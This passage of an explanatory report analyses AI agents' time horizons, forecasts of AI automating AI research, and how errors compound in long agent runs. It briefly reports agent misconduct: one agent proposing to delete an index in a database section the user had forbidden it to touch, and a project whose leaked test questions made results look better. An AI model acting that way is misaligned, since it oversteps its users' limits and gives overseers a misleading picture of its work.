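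She thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that no written plan captures, and dividing a six-month project into parts that nobody needs that understanding to complete might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and can do tedious work, so they can keep far more records than a human team would, and the approach may work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. A colleague of hers has instead proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

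### Growth faster than exponential

If Cotra is even partly right, each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Going from one hour to two requires an agent to hold more in mind, while going from one year to two may mostly require it to do more of the same. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time. In either case, the formula's constant doubling time would be wrong, and horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

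A simple version assumes that the next doubling takes D months and that each later one takes a fixed fraction r less time than the one before. If D is 3.6 months and r is 10%, the doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then about 2.9, and so on. The time for n doublings is

time = D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total approaches D / r without exceeding it. In this example the limit is 36 months. The horizon would pass any given length within that time, so the curve reaches infinity on a finite date.

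The next table applies the formula to a present horizon of 40 hours and a next doubling that takes 3.6 months. A working lifetime here means 80,000 hours, or 40 years at 2,000 hours a year. Like the earlier results, these are calculations, not forecasts.

| Shrinkage per doubling (r) | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to a working lifetime | Months to any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
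| 0% | 7.4 | 20 | 39 | never |
| 5% | 7.2 | 18 | 31 | 72 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 13 | 16 | 18 |

Shrinking doubling times hardly affect the projected date for month-long tasks. Only two doublings remain, so even if each takes 20% less time than the one before, the date comes less than a month earlier. The shrinkage matters more for tasks that take a working year, and it determines the projected date for anything longer. People who disagree about it can therefore agree on when agents will reach month-long tasks and still differ by decades on when they will reach longer ones.

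The record doesn't determine the value of r. The best horizon grew from GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 to 40 hours in September 2026, which is about 16 doublings in seven and a half years, or one every 5.6 months on average. A doubling time that shrank steadily by about 5.5% per doubling, ending at today's 3.6 months, would produce that total. A single drop around 2024, from a constant seven months to a constant 3.6, would produce roughly the same total. If the steady shrinkage continues, the horizon becomes infinite in about five and a half years, while after a single drop it never does. The projection also depends on the current doubling time. Using METR's 89 days instead of 3.6 months, the steady shrinkage would have to be about 7.6% per doubling, and the horizon would become infinite in a little over three years.

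Kwa and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line has only two parameters, a level and a slope, which they estimated from 12 frontier models. A shrinkage rate would have been a third parameter, estimated mostly from the last few models, which have the widest intervals.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has relied on this trend more heavily than any other forecasters. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The group's forecasts start from a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when AI will reach this milestone, the group has to decide how long a time horizon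 the milestone requires.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before that milestone. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher also published a simplified version of this model, which estimates when AI will have automated nearly all of AI research and development.

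The forecast dates moved earlier again in spring 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The group cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, which by itself removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling.

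Kokotajlo's reduction was a judgement, since no measurement links a one-year or three-year horizon to the point when a company could do without its engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth will be, and that this leads to vastly different predictions.

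The forecasters therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract one from uplift, so an engineer working at 1.5 times the old speed counts as 0.5, and estimate how long this number takes to double. Then they extend the curve until uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide. Because uplift measures real work directly, they don't have to guess what time horizon is sufficient. But they still have to choose an uplift threshold, and estimates of uplift often rest on what engineers believe about their own speed.

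By November the horizon trend was no longer the main basis for the group's forecasts. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would chose to rely on, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

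*AI 2027* overestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. According to Naam, it predicted that by late 2026 agents would be finishing tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. A horizon of one working week is well short of that. The speed-up from AI thus seems to have come sooner than predicted, even though horizons have grown more slowly. Unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far ahead of the public ones, AI can speed up research considerably before it reaches a month-long horizon.

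Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought many people were only now catching up with what the companies had been telling them for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She also called for much more and much better evidence. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the public report, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate the new dates depend on.

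### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All these projections assume that whatever has lengthened horizons will continue to do so. For most of the period since 2019, horizons and the computing power used to train the models both grew about threefold a year. If compute was the cause, horizon growth must slow when companies can no longer afford to increase compute at that rate, perhaps around 2030, when further increases would cost trillions of dollars. On either doubling time, the 50% horizon reaches a month well before then.

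The faster growth since 2024 is more vulnerable to a slowdown. One explanation is that companies began to use a much larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can raise the amount fiftyfold by moving half its budget there, but it can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If this shift caused the faster growth, the doubling time should lengthen again towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

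The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains have come largely from letting models use more inference, the computing done while a model works on a task, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, extra inference adds to the cost of every task. A longer horizon achieved this way becomes useless when the agent costs more than the person it replaces.

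That limit looks distant for now. A month-long task costs more than $8,000 in human labour at METR's rates, so an agent whose attempt costs $100 could use 80 times as much computing and still cost less than a human. Something other than compute also seems to have contributed to recent growth, since horizons grew roughly tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate. Shifting compute to reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, but that shift is itself a gain in efficiency, and companies may find others.

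Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its report on Anthropic, METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this acceleration, and it attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. Their inputs cover more than the compute METR examined, so the two findings are partly compatible, but they can't both be right about the largest cause.

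METR had far better access to the data. It warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the visit.

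The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown so far, but both arguments for a slowdown are consistent with one starting in 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months at the start of that year, the 50% horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2027, about three months later than on the fast trend. The 80% horizon would reach a month in the autumn of 2028, ten or eleven months later than on the fast trend.

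## What a horizon says about reliability

A 50% horizon gives one point on an agent's success curve. It doesn't show how often the agent would finish a task ten times as long, or how short a task has to be before the agent almost never fails. Anyone who wants to hand over the data-ordering project needs to know more of the curve.

### How small errors compound

People who doubt that agents will ever do long projects alone often argue from small error rates. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins the final result. It would get through all 167 hours of the data-ordering project without such a mistake only 19% of the time, since 0.99^167 is about 0.19. Cutting the hourly risk to 0.1% raises the success rate to 85%.

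In general, if q is the probability of getting through one hour, the probability of getting through t hours is q^t. The half-life h is the task length at which this probability has fallen to one half. Then q^h = 1/2, so q = 2^(−1/h), and

success = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula. Here t is the time a human would need for the task, as in METR's measurements, and the half-life is the 50% horizon. The hazard rate is the chance of fatal failure in the next hour, given that none has happened so far. It is constant, so an agent that reaches the last hour is as likely to ruin the project then as it was in the first.

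An agent with a half-life of h hours succeeds at a month-long task (167 hours) with probability 2^(−167/h). For that probability to be 80%, h must be 167 / 0.322, or about 519 hours, more than three times the length of the task. An agent with that half-life makes an average of one fatal mistake in roughly 750 hours of work.

This arithmetic assumes that the risk stays constant during a task and is the same for all tasks of the same length. Both assumptions are disputed.

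### Three curves through one horizon

The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail, drops the first assumption:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape k determines how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as before. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail at any given moment.

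METR's own curve, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), is log-logistic. Beyond the horizon, it falls much more gently than the constant-hazard curve. Doubling the length of a very long task divides the success rate by 2^β, which is about 1.8 if β is 0.85. With a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 10% becomes 1%.

In the next table, each curve has the same 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The Weibull curve has a shape parameter of 0.7 and the log-logistic curve has a slope of 0.85, both within the range researchers have fitted to real agents.

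| Human time of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| 167 hours | 0.07% | 3% | 12% |

The Weibull and log-logistic columns are almost identical up to 16 hours, and no realistic number of test runs could distinguish them. On month-long tasks they differ by a factor of four, and the log-logistic figure is more than 160 times the constant-hazard figure. The same measured horizon is therefore compatible with an agent that practically never finishes a month-long project and with one that finishes one in eight.

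### From a constant hazard to a falling one

The philosopher Toby Ord argued for the constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), two months after METR published its trend. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not run a formal comparison, and asked for one.

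His explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. The predicted success rate is the same however the chain is divided, so an hour's task can count as six ten-minute tasks or as a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute ones. This also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply go on to do a second. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 50% chance of finishing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of finishing both.

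On this view, agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Ord calculated that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon a seventh and its 99% horizon a seventieth, with each further nine of reliability dividing the length by ten. He also took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, since a repaired mistake would not make the task fail.

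A constant hazard fit METR's data on people less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another possible explanation he gave, a more mundane one, is that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person has a constant hazard, the successes on long tasks come mostly from the most able people, so the pooled curve flattens out. In a footnote he added that the same could happen to an agent's curve if some tasks are riskier per hour than others.

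Gus Hamilton (January 2026) refitted METR's data with Weibull curves to see whether agents on long tasks show anything like a pattern found in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer at a thousand times the rate, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing cellular errors. For every AI model he tested, the fitted shape parameter was below 1, which he read as a hazard that falls as the task goes on. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9. For people the shape was about 0.37, which means their hazard falls much more steeply.

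Hamilton also found that stronger models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower shape parameter. If the fits are right, companies have been making agents less error-prone at every stage of a task without making their error rate fall as the task goes on, the way people's does. He was cautious about this because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data. The Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven.

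On 4 February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He did so because the fitted shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, whose fitted shape was close to that of other agents, even though its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon are what a low, human-like shape would produce.

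For workers with the same 50% horizon, a lower shape means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, a worker with a shape of 0.6 succeeds 6% of the time, while one with the human shape of 0.37 succeeds 20% of the time. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, their success rates are 84% and 74%, respectively.

### Why the curve can't reveal what happens within a task

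Ord's footnote matters more than the choice between his curve and Hamilton's. A horizon curve compares separate tasks of different lengths rather than following an agent through one task, so the drop in success from short tasks to long ones reflects both what happens during a run and how the tasks differ.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent's half-life is two hours on hard tasks and 32 hours on easy ones, and the hazard is constant in both cases.

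| Human time of task | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks together | One constant hazard, set to match at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

The agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task, but its combined success rate falls far more slowly than a single constant hazard allows, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Someone who knew only the combined rates might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works.

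Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turned this into a theorem. In Zhao's model each task has its own difficulty Z, which multiplies the hazard, and an agent's chance of success at that task is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k is the shape within a single task. Averaging p over tasks of different difficulty gives the horizon curve. Averaging always flattens the curve, so its slope gives only a lower bound on k. Zhao proves that, given a suitable spread of difficulty, a log-logistic curve with slope β can arise from any k of β or more, but from no smaller k. A slope of 0.85 therefore fits a slightly falling hazard (k = 0.9), a constant one (k = 1) and a steeply rising one (k = 3) equally well, however many tasks METR adds.

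The same holds for Weibull fits. Hamilton's shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 are lower limits on the shape within a task, so they don't show that the hazard falls. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of very mixed difficulty, an ordinary Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the shapes of Hamilton's best models. The data therefore could not support the inference behind Ord's change of mind in February, although he was right that a single exponential does not describe how success falls across METR's tasks.

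### What a second run adds

METR's repeated runs of each task contain information that the curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p². Squaring p doubles the exponent:

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. This is true for every value of Z, so it remains true after averaging. With a constant hazard, two runs should both succeed at four-hour tasks exactly as often as one run succeeds at eight-hour tasks. In the example with hard and easy tasks, both rates are 45%. The task for the single run would be less than twice as long with a rising hazard, and more than twice as long with a falling one.

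Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. Across more than 600 combinations of AI model and statistical method, no 95% interval contained only values that indicate a falling hazard. Many of these analyses reuse the same runs, so they amount to far fewer than 600 separate confirmations. Failing to find a falling hazard also does not rule one out.

Some results point to a rising hazard. Zhao focused on frontier models, defined as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the older data, the intervals for all five frontier models included only rising hazards, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs that METR had started at different times. GPT-5 succeeded in both of two runs at a task about as often as it succeeded in one run at a task only 1.23 times as long. In the newer data, nine of ten frontier models showed a rising hazard in the main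 analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

These findings depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The runs must be independent, because a fault in shared equipment or near-identical choices by the AI model would make their outcomes match too often, which would look like a rising hazard. Short and long tasks must have the same mix of difficulty, and the horizon curve must be log-logistic. A four-hour task must also resemble the first half of an eight-hour one, since METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without that last assumption, a high k shows only that difficulty grows faster than human time, not that agents become more likely to fail the longer they work.

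Zhao's negative result, that a horizon curve cannot show whether the hazard falls, is much stronger than the case for a rising hazard. The negative result has a short proof, and readers can check the algebra for repeated runs in one line, whereas the case for a rising hazard depends on which tasks one keeps. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and takes responsibility for results checked personally. To settle whether the hazard rises or falls, researchers would have to run agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

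### Half of the time, or half of the tasks

Repeated runs also help show whether extra attempts would be useful in practice. For example, a company might give an agent twenty month-long projects at the agent's 50% horizon. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, three attempts per project would produce at least one success on an average of 87.5% of the projects, and five attempts on about 97%. If the agent instead always succeeds at ten projects and always fails at the other ten, more attempts add nothing, but the company could learn which kinds of project the agent can do, assign it only those, and have nearly all of them succeed.

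Real agents are in between, closer to the second case than a plain reading of METR's curve implies. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at METR's repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. If each run had been an independent draw from the fitted curve, this would have happened in about 60% of pairs. Some agreement is inevitable because every model almost always succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at others, but the 60% already accounts for the part that task length explains. The agreement beyond that comes from differences between tasks of equal length, or from faults that recur across runs.

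METR found that, of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the agent always solved a third, never solved a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, one attempt succeeds half the time overall. With three attempts, the agent solves 62.5% of tasks at least once, and more attempts can't raise that above 67%. All three attempts succeed on 37.5% of tasks, compared with 12.5% if every task had a 50% chance of success, so the agent is more consistent than its 50% score suggests.

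A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, measured consistency directly. Averaged over models, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every run were an independent draw from a log-logistic curve with slope 0.85, that length would be about seven times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

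Retrying also helps only if someone can recognize the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests but not for the data-ordering project. Choosing suitable projects beforehand would help more, but it requires knowing what makes a project hard for an agent, and how long a project would take a person explains only part of that difficulty.

### The dispute over the 50% bar

When METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that METR's graph could no longer measure the model's limits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR was running out of tasks only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. Requiring 80% would leave plenty of room to measure further progress, and requiring 95% would leave even more. He called reliability the key problem with generative AI and wrote that "a graph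 that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance". Nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether the curves for those success rates will keep rising.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to keep pace with the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has done. Ord's first paper offers a possible reason. If each generation of agents halves the hazard rate, the horizon at every level of reliability doubles, because each is a fixed fraction of the half-life. Hamilton's finding that the shape did not change with stronger models also supports METR's view, since the fractions stay fixed only if the shape does.

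But METR warns that the two trends are not fully separate evidence, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Better results on very long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve.

Parallel trends also leave a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 2/β doublings after the 50% horizon does, where β is the curve's slope. In Zhao's fits to the newer data, the slope was about 0.90 for o3, a lag of 2.2 doublings, and about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of 3.3. If slopes are getting flatter, reliability is falling further behind, and Marcus has a valid point that METR's reply doesn't address.

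A March analysis by METR (2026) gives some reason to think that the flattening is an artefact. The logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole fit. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the record was strictly better. METR also fitted a single slope to all models, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the other curves. With a single slope, the 50% and 80% trends are exactly parallel by assumption.

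The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that demanding the same success rate at every task length understates how fast AI is approaching human performance, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. In METR's tests, people failed at about half of the tasks of a minute or longer, though METR notes that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Requiring a 99% success rate would leave people with hardly any horizon either. This is a fair point about comparing agents with people, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to trust a result.

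Marcus is right that no one has measured horizons at very high reliability, and METR does not claim otherwise. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than its whole task set contained in early 2026. It also estimates that the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%.

### Which forecasts depend on the curve

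All three curves pass through the same point, so the date at which the 50% horizon reaches a month hardly depends on the choice of curve. The choice matters more as the required reliability rises. The table below shows the 50% horizon an agent would need for a given success rate on 167-hour tasks, using the same shape and slope as before.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.85 |
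|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | 519 hours | 843 hours | 853 hours |
| 90% | 1,100 hours | 2,500 hours | 2,200 hours |
| 99% | 11,500 hours | 71,000 hours | 37,000 hours |

The two curves that predict more successes beyond the horizon also predict more failures well short of it, so they require a longer horizon before an agent is reliable on month-long tasks. For 80% success, the required horizon differs between curves by only about 0.7 of a doubling. For 99%, it ranges from nearly six working years to 35, a difference of 2.6 doublings.

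The gap at 99% is even larger with other parameters. Using Hamilton's fits, Ord put the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one, a difference of more than four doublings. At the doubling times reported so far, that would shift a forecast by roughly 15 to 30 months. In METR's comparison in March, the Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve predicted unseen results about equally well, so the data don't favour either curve.

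This problem also affects forecasts based on the 80% horizon, such as those of the AI Futures Project, but less severely. For Opus 4.6, METR found that reasonable choices of method changed the 80% horizon by a factor of two and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) distinguishes success at a task of typical difficulty from success averaged over all tasks of the same length. According to Zhao's summary, the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten between the two. A forecaster who wants to know how an agent will do on whatever projects come up needs the average, which gives a shorter 80% horizon because hard tasks lower the success rate.

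Estimates of how often today's agents would finish a month-long task depend heavily on the choice of curve, though less as horizons grow. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the one working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, the three curves give success rates of 6%, 15% and 23%. Even this narrower range is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks behind METR's curves in early 2026 took longer than 30 hours.

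The extrapolation also assumes that extra human time will keep adding difficulty at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that this rate varies even within METR's range. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI models, so a tenfold gain in horizon from three minutes to 30 took much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours. They see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the straight line fitted to shorter ones. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a week and a month, agents could become reliable at month-long tasks sooner than any of the three curves implies, but if it rises more steeply, they could take much longer.

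## How errors spread in a long run, and how they are contained

Some researchers study what happens within a run, which horizon curves can't show, by giving a model an artificial task and controlling everything it sees. Others read the records of real runs step by step.

### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they can't keep doing it. They built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

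The test used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They made mistakes when they had to keep a running total while looking numbers up.

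If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is the constant-hazard curve again, with steps in place of hours. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step run. At 99.9%, the run can be 693 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.99% about 6,900. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress would appear to level off near 100% on a test of single steps, while the length of run the model can complete grows a hundredfold.

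The formula assumes that p is constant, but in the experiment accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a clean record, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start because the text was longer, though this effect almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. With mistakes in the record, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in a likely way, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

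These results come from older models, none from after 2025, and self-conditioning appeared in those that weren't specifically trained to reason before answering. Qwen3 models with that training showed no sign of self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at a time with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while even very large models that answered directly managed six at most. Today's agents reason before they act, so this narrow form of self-conditioning probably doesn't affect them much.

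In real work, a mistake stays in the record and also changes files, data and plans that later steps depend on, so even careful reasoning about a corrupted file gives a wrong result.

### How mistakes spread through real runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and several open models. Of these, 1,851 were tasks in a text terminal, 565 were repairs to open-source software and 102 were analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any route to a solution. Two annotators working separately agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

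For the first two kinds of task, the researchers had a verdict on every step, so they could compare what follows a correct step with what follows a wrong one.

| | Software repairs | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Ratio of the two | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Agent solves the task despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

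Pooling easy and hard runs, which also flattens a horizon curve, could produce some of this clustering, but probably not most of it. If half the runs had a constant error rate of 1% per step and the other half 9%, a wrong step would be only 1.7 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

The mistakes that annotators saw most often, rejected commands and repeated actions, were mostly the result of earlier mistakes. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning. New mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. In 84% of the failed runs the final step looked correct, so someone who read only the end would have missed the failure.

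Agents recovered far more often in software repairs, even though they overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases. A failing test or an error message then exposed it, and a passing test confirmed the repair. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but no comparable signal showed whether they had fixed it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. In the biological analyses, they tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unrepaired, though that sample is small.

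Rahman and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than on the scaffold around the model. They did not test the same task with and without feedback, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the low rate of unprompted discovery. If it is right, errors like the one in the data-ordering project are hard to recover from, because the leaked test questions caused no error message and made the results look better.

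Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, deliberately made tasks longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, either adds necessary steps to short tasks, such as extra permission checks in an operating system, or joins several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4, models from 2025, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

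Success typically held steady or declined gently as tasks were first extended, then collapsed. The collapse came very early on website tasks and much later on database and operating system tasks. If the risk per subtask were constant, the steepest losses would come at the start. A plateau followed by a drop suggests that later subtasks are riskier than earlier ones, which agrees with the falling accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

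The HORIZON team divided failures into seven types and reported that planning errors and forgetting come to dominate as tasks get longer. Forgetting here means that the agent stops following an instruction that is still in its context. In one example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there while tidying up. The evidence for this trend is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. The paper's main chart of failure types breaks them down by kind of task, not by length, and an AI model assigned the types. The team checked the model against one human annotator on 40 runs, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.84), better than two human annotators agreed with each other (0.61).

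### Evidence that nobody used

A third study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the mistake that started it. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, such as a web page that didn't show what an agent believed it showed. In nearly nine out of ten of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction.

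An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. The agents usually then tried again or made a new plan, but the new plan changed the next action without correcting the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. No response fully removed the original error. However, the sample included only failed runs, so it would have left out most runs in which the agents repaired their mistake. An AI model also did all the annotation, with no check on how far people would agree with it. Independent human labels partly confirm its account of where errors began, falling within one step of it in 59% of the runs that had them.

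A common safeguard is to save the agent's state at intervals and return to the last good copy when something fails. This would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault.

### What this means for independent errors

The simple argument from compounding errors assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error. In these studies, a mistake made further mistakes more likely, and in some, errors also became more likely as the run got longer. Clustering by itself, with the average error rate unchanged, leaves more runs free of mistakes than the simple argument implies.

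In the software repair sample, the two error rates in the table imply that about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, 25% of 28-step runs, the average length in that sample, would contain none. But the risk after a correct step is only 3.0%, so about 43% of such runs contain no mistakes, and the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs. Compounding the average error rate per step therefore underestimates both how often an agent finishes without a mistake and how many mistakes a run contains once it has made one.

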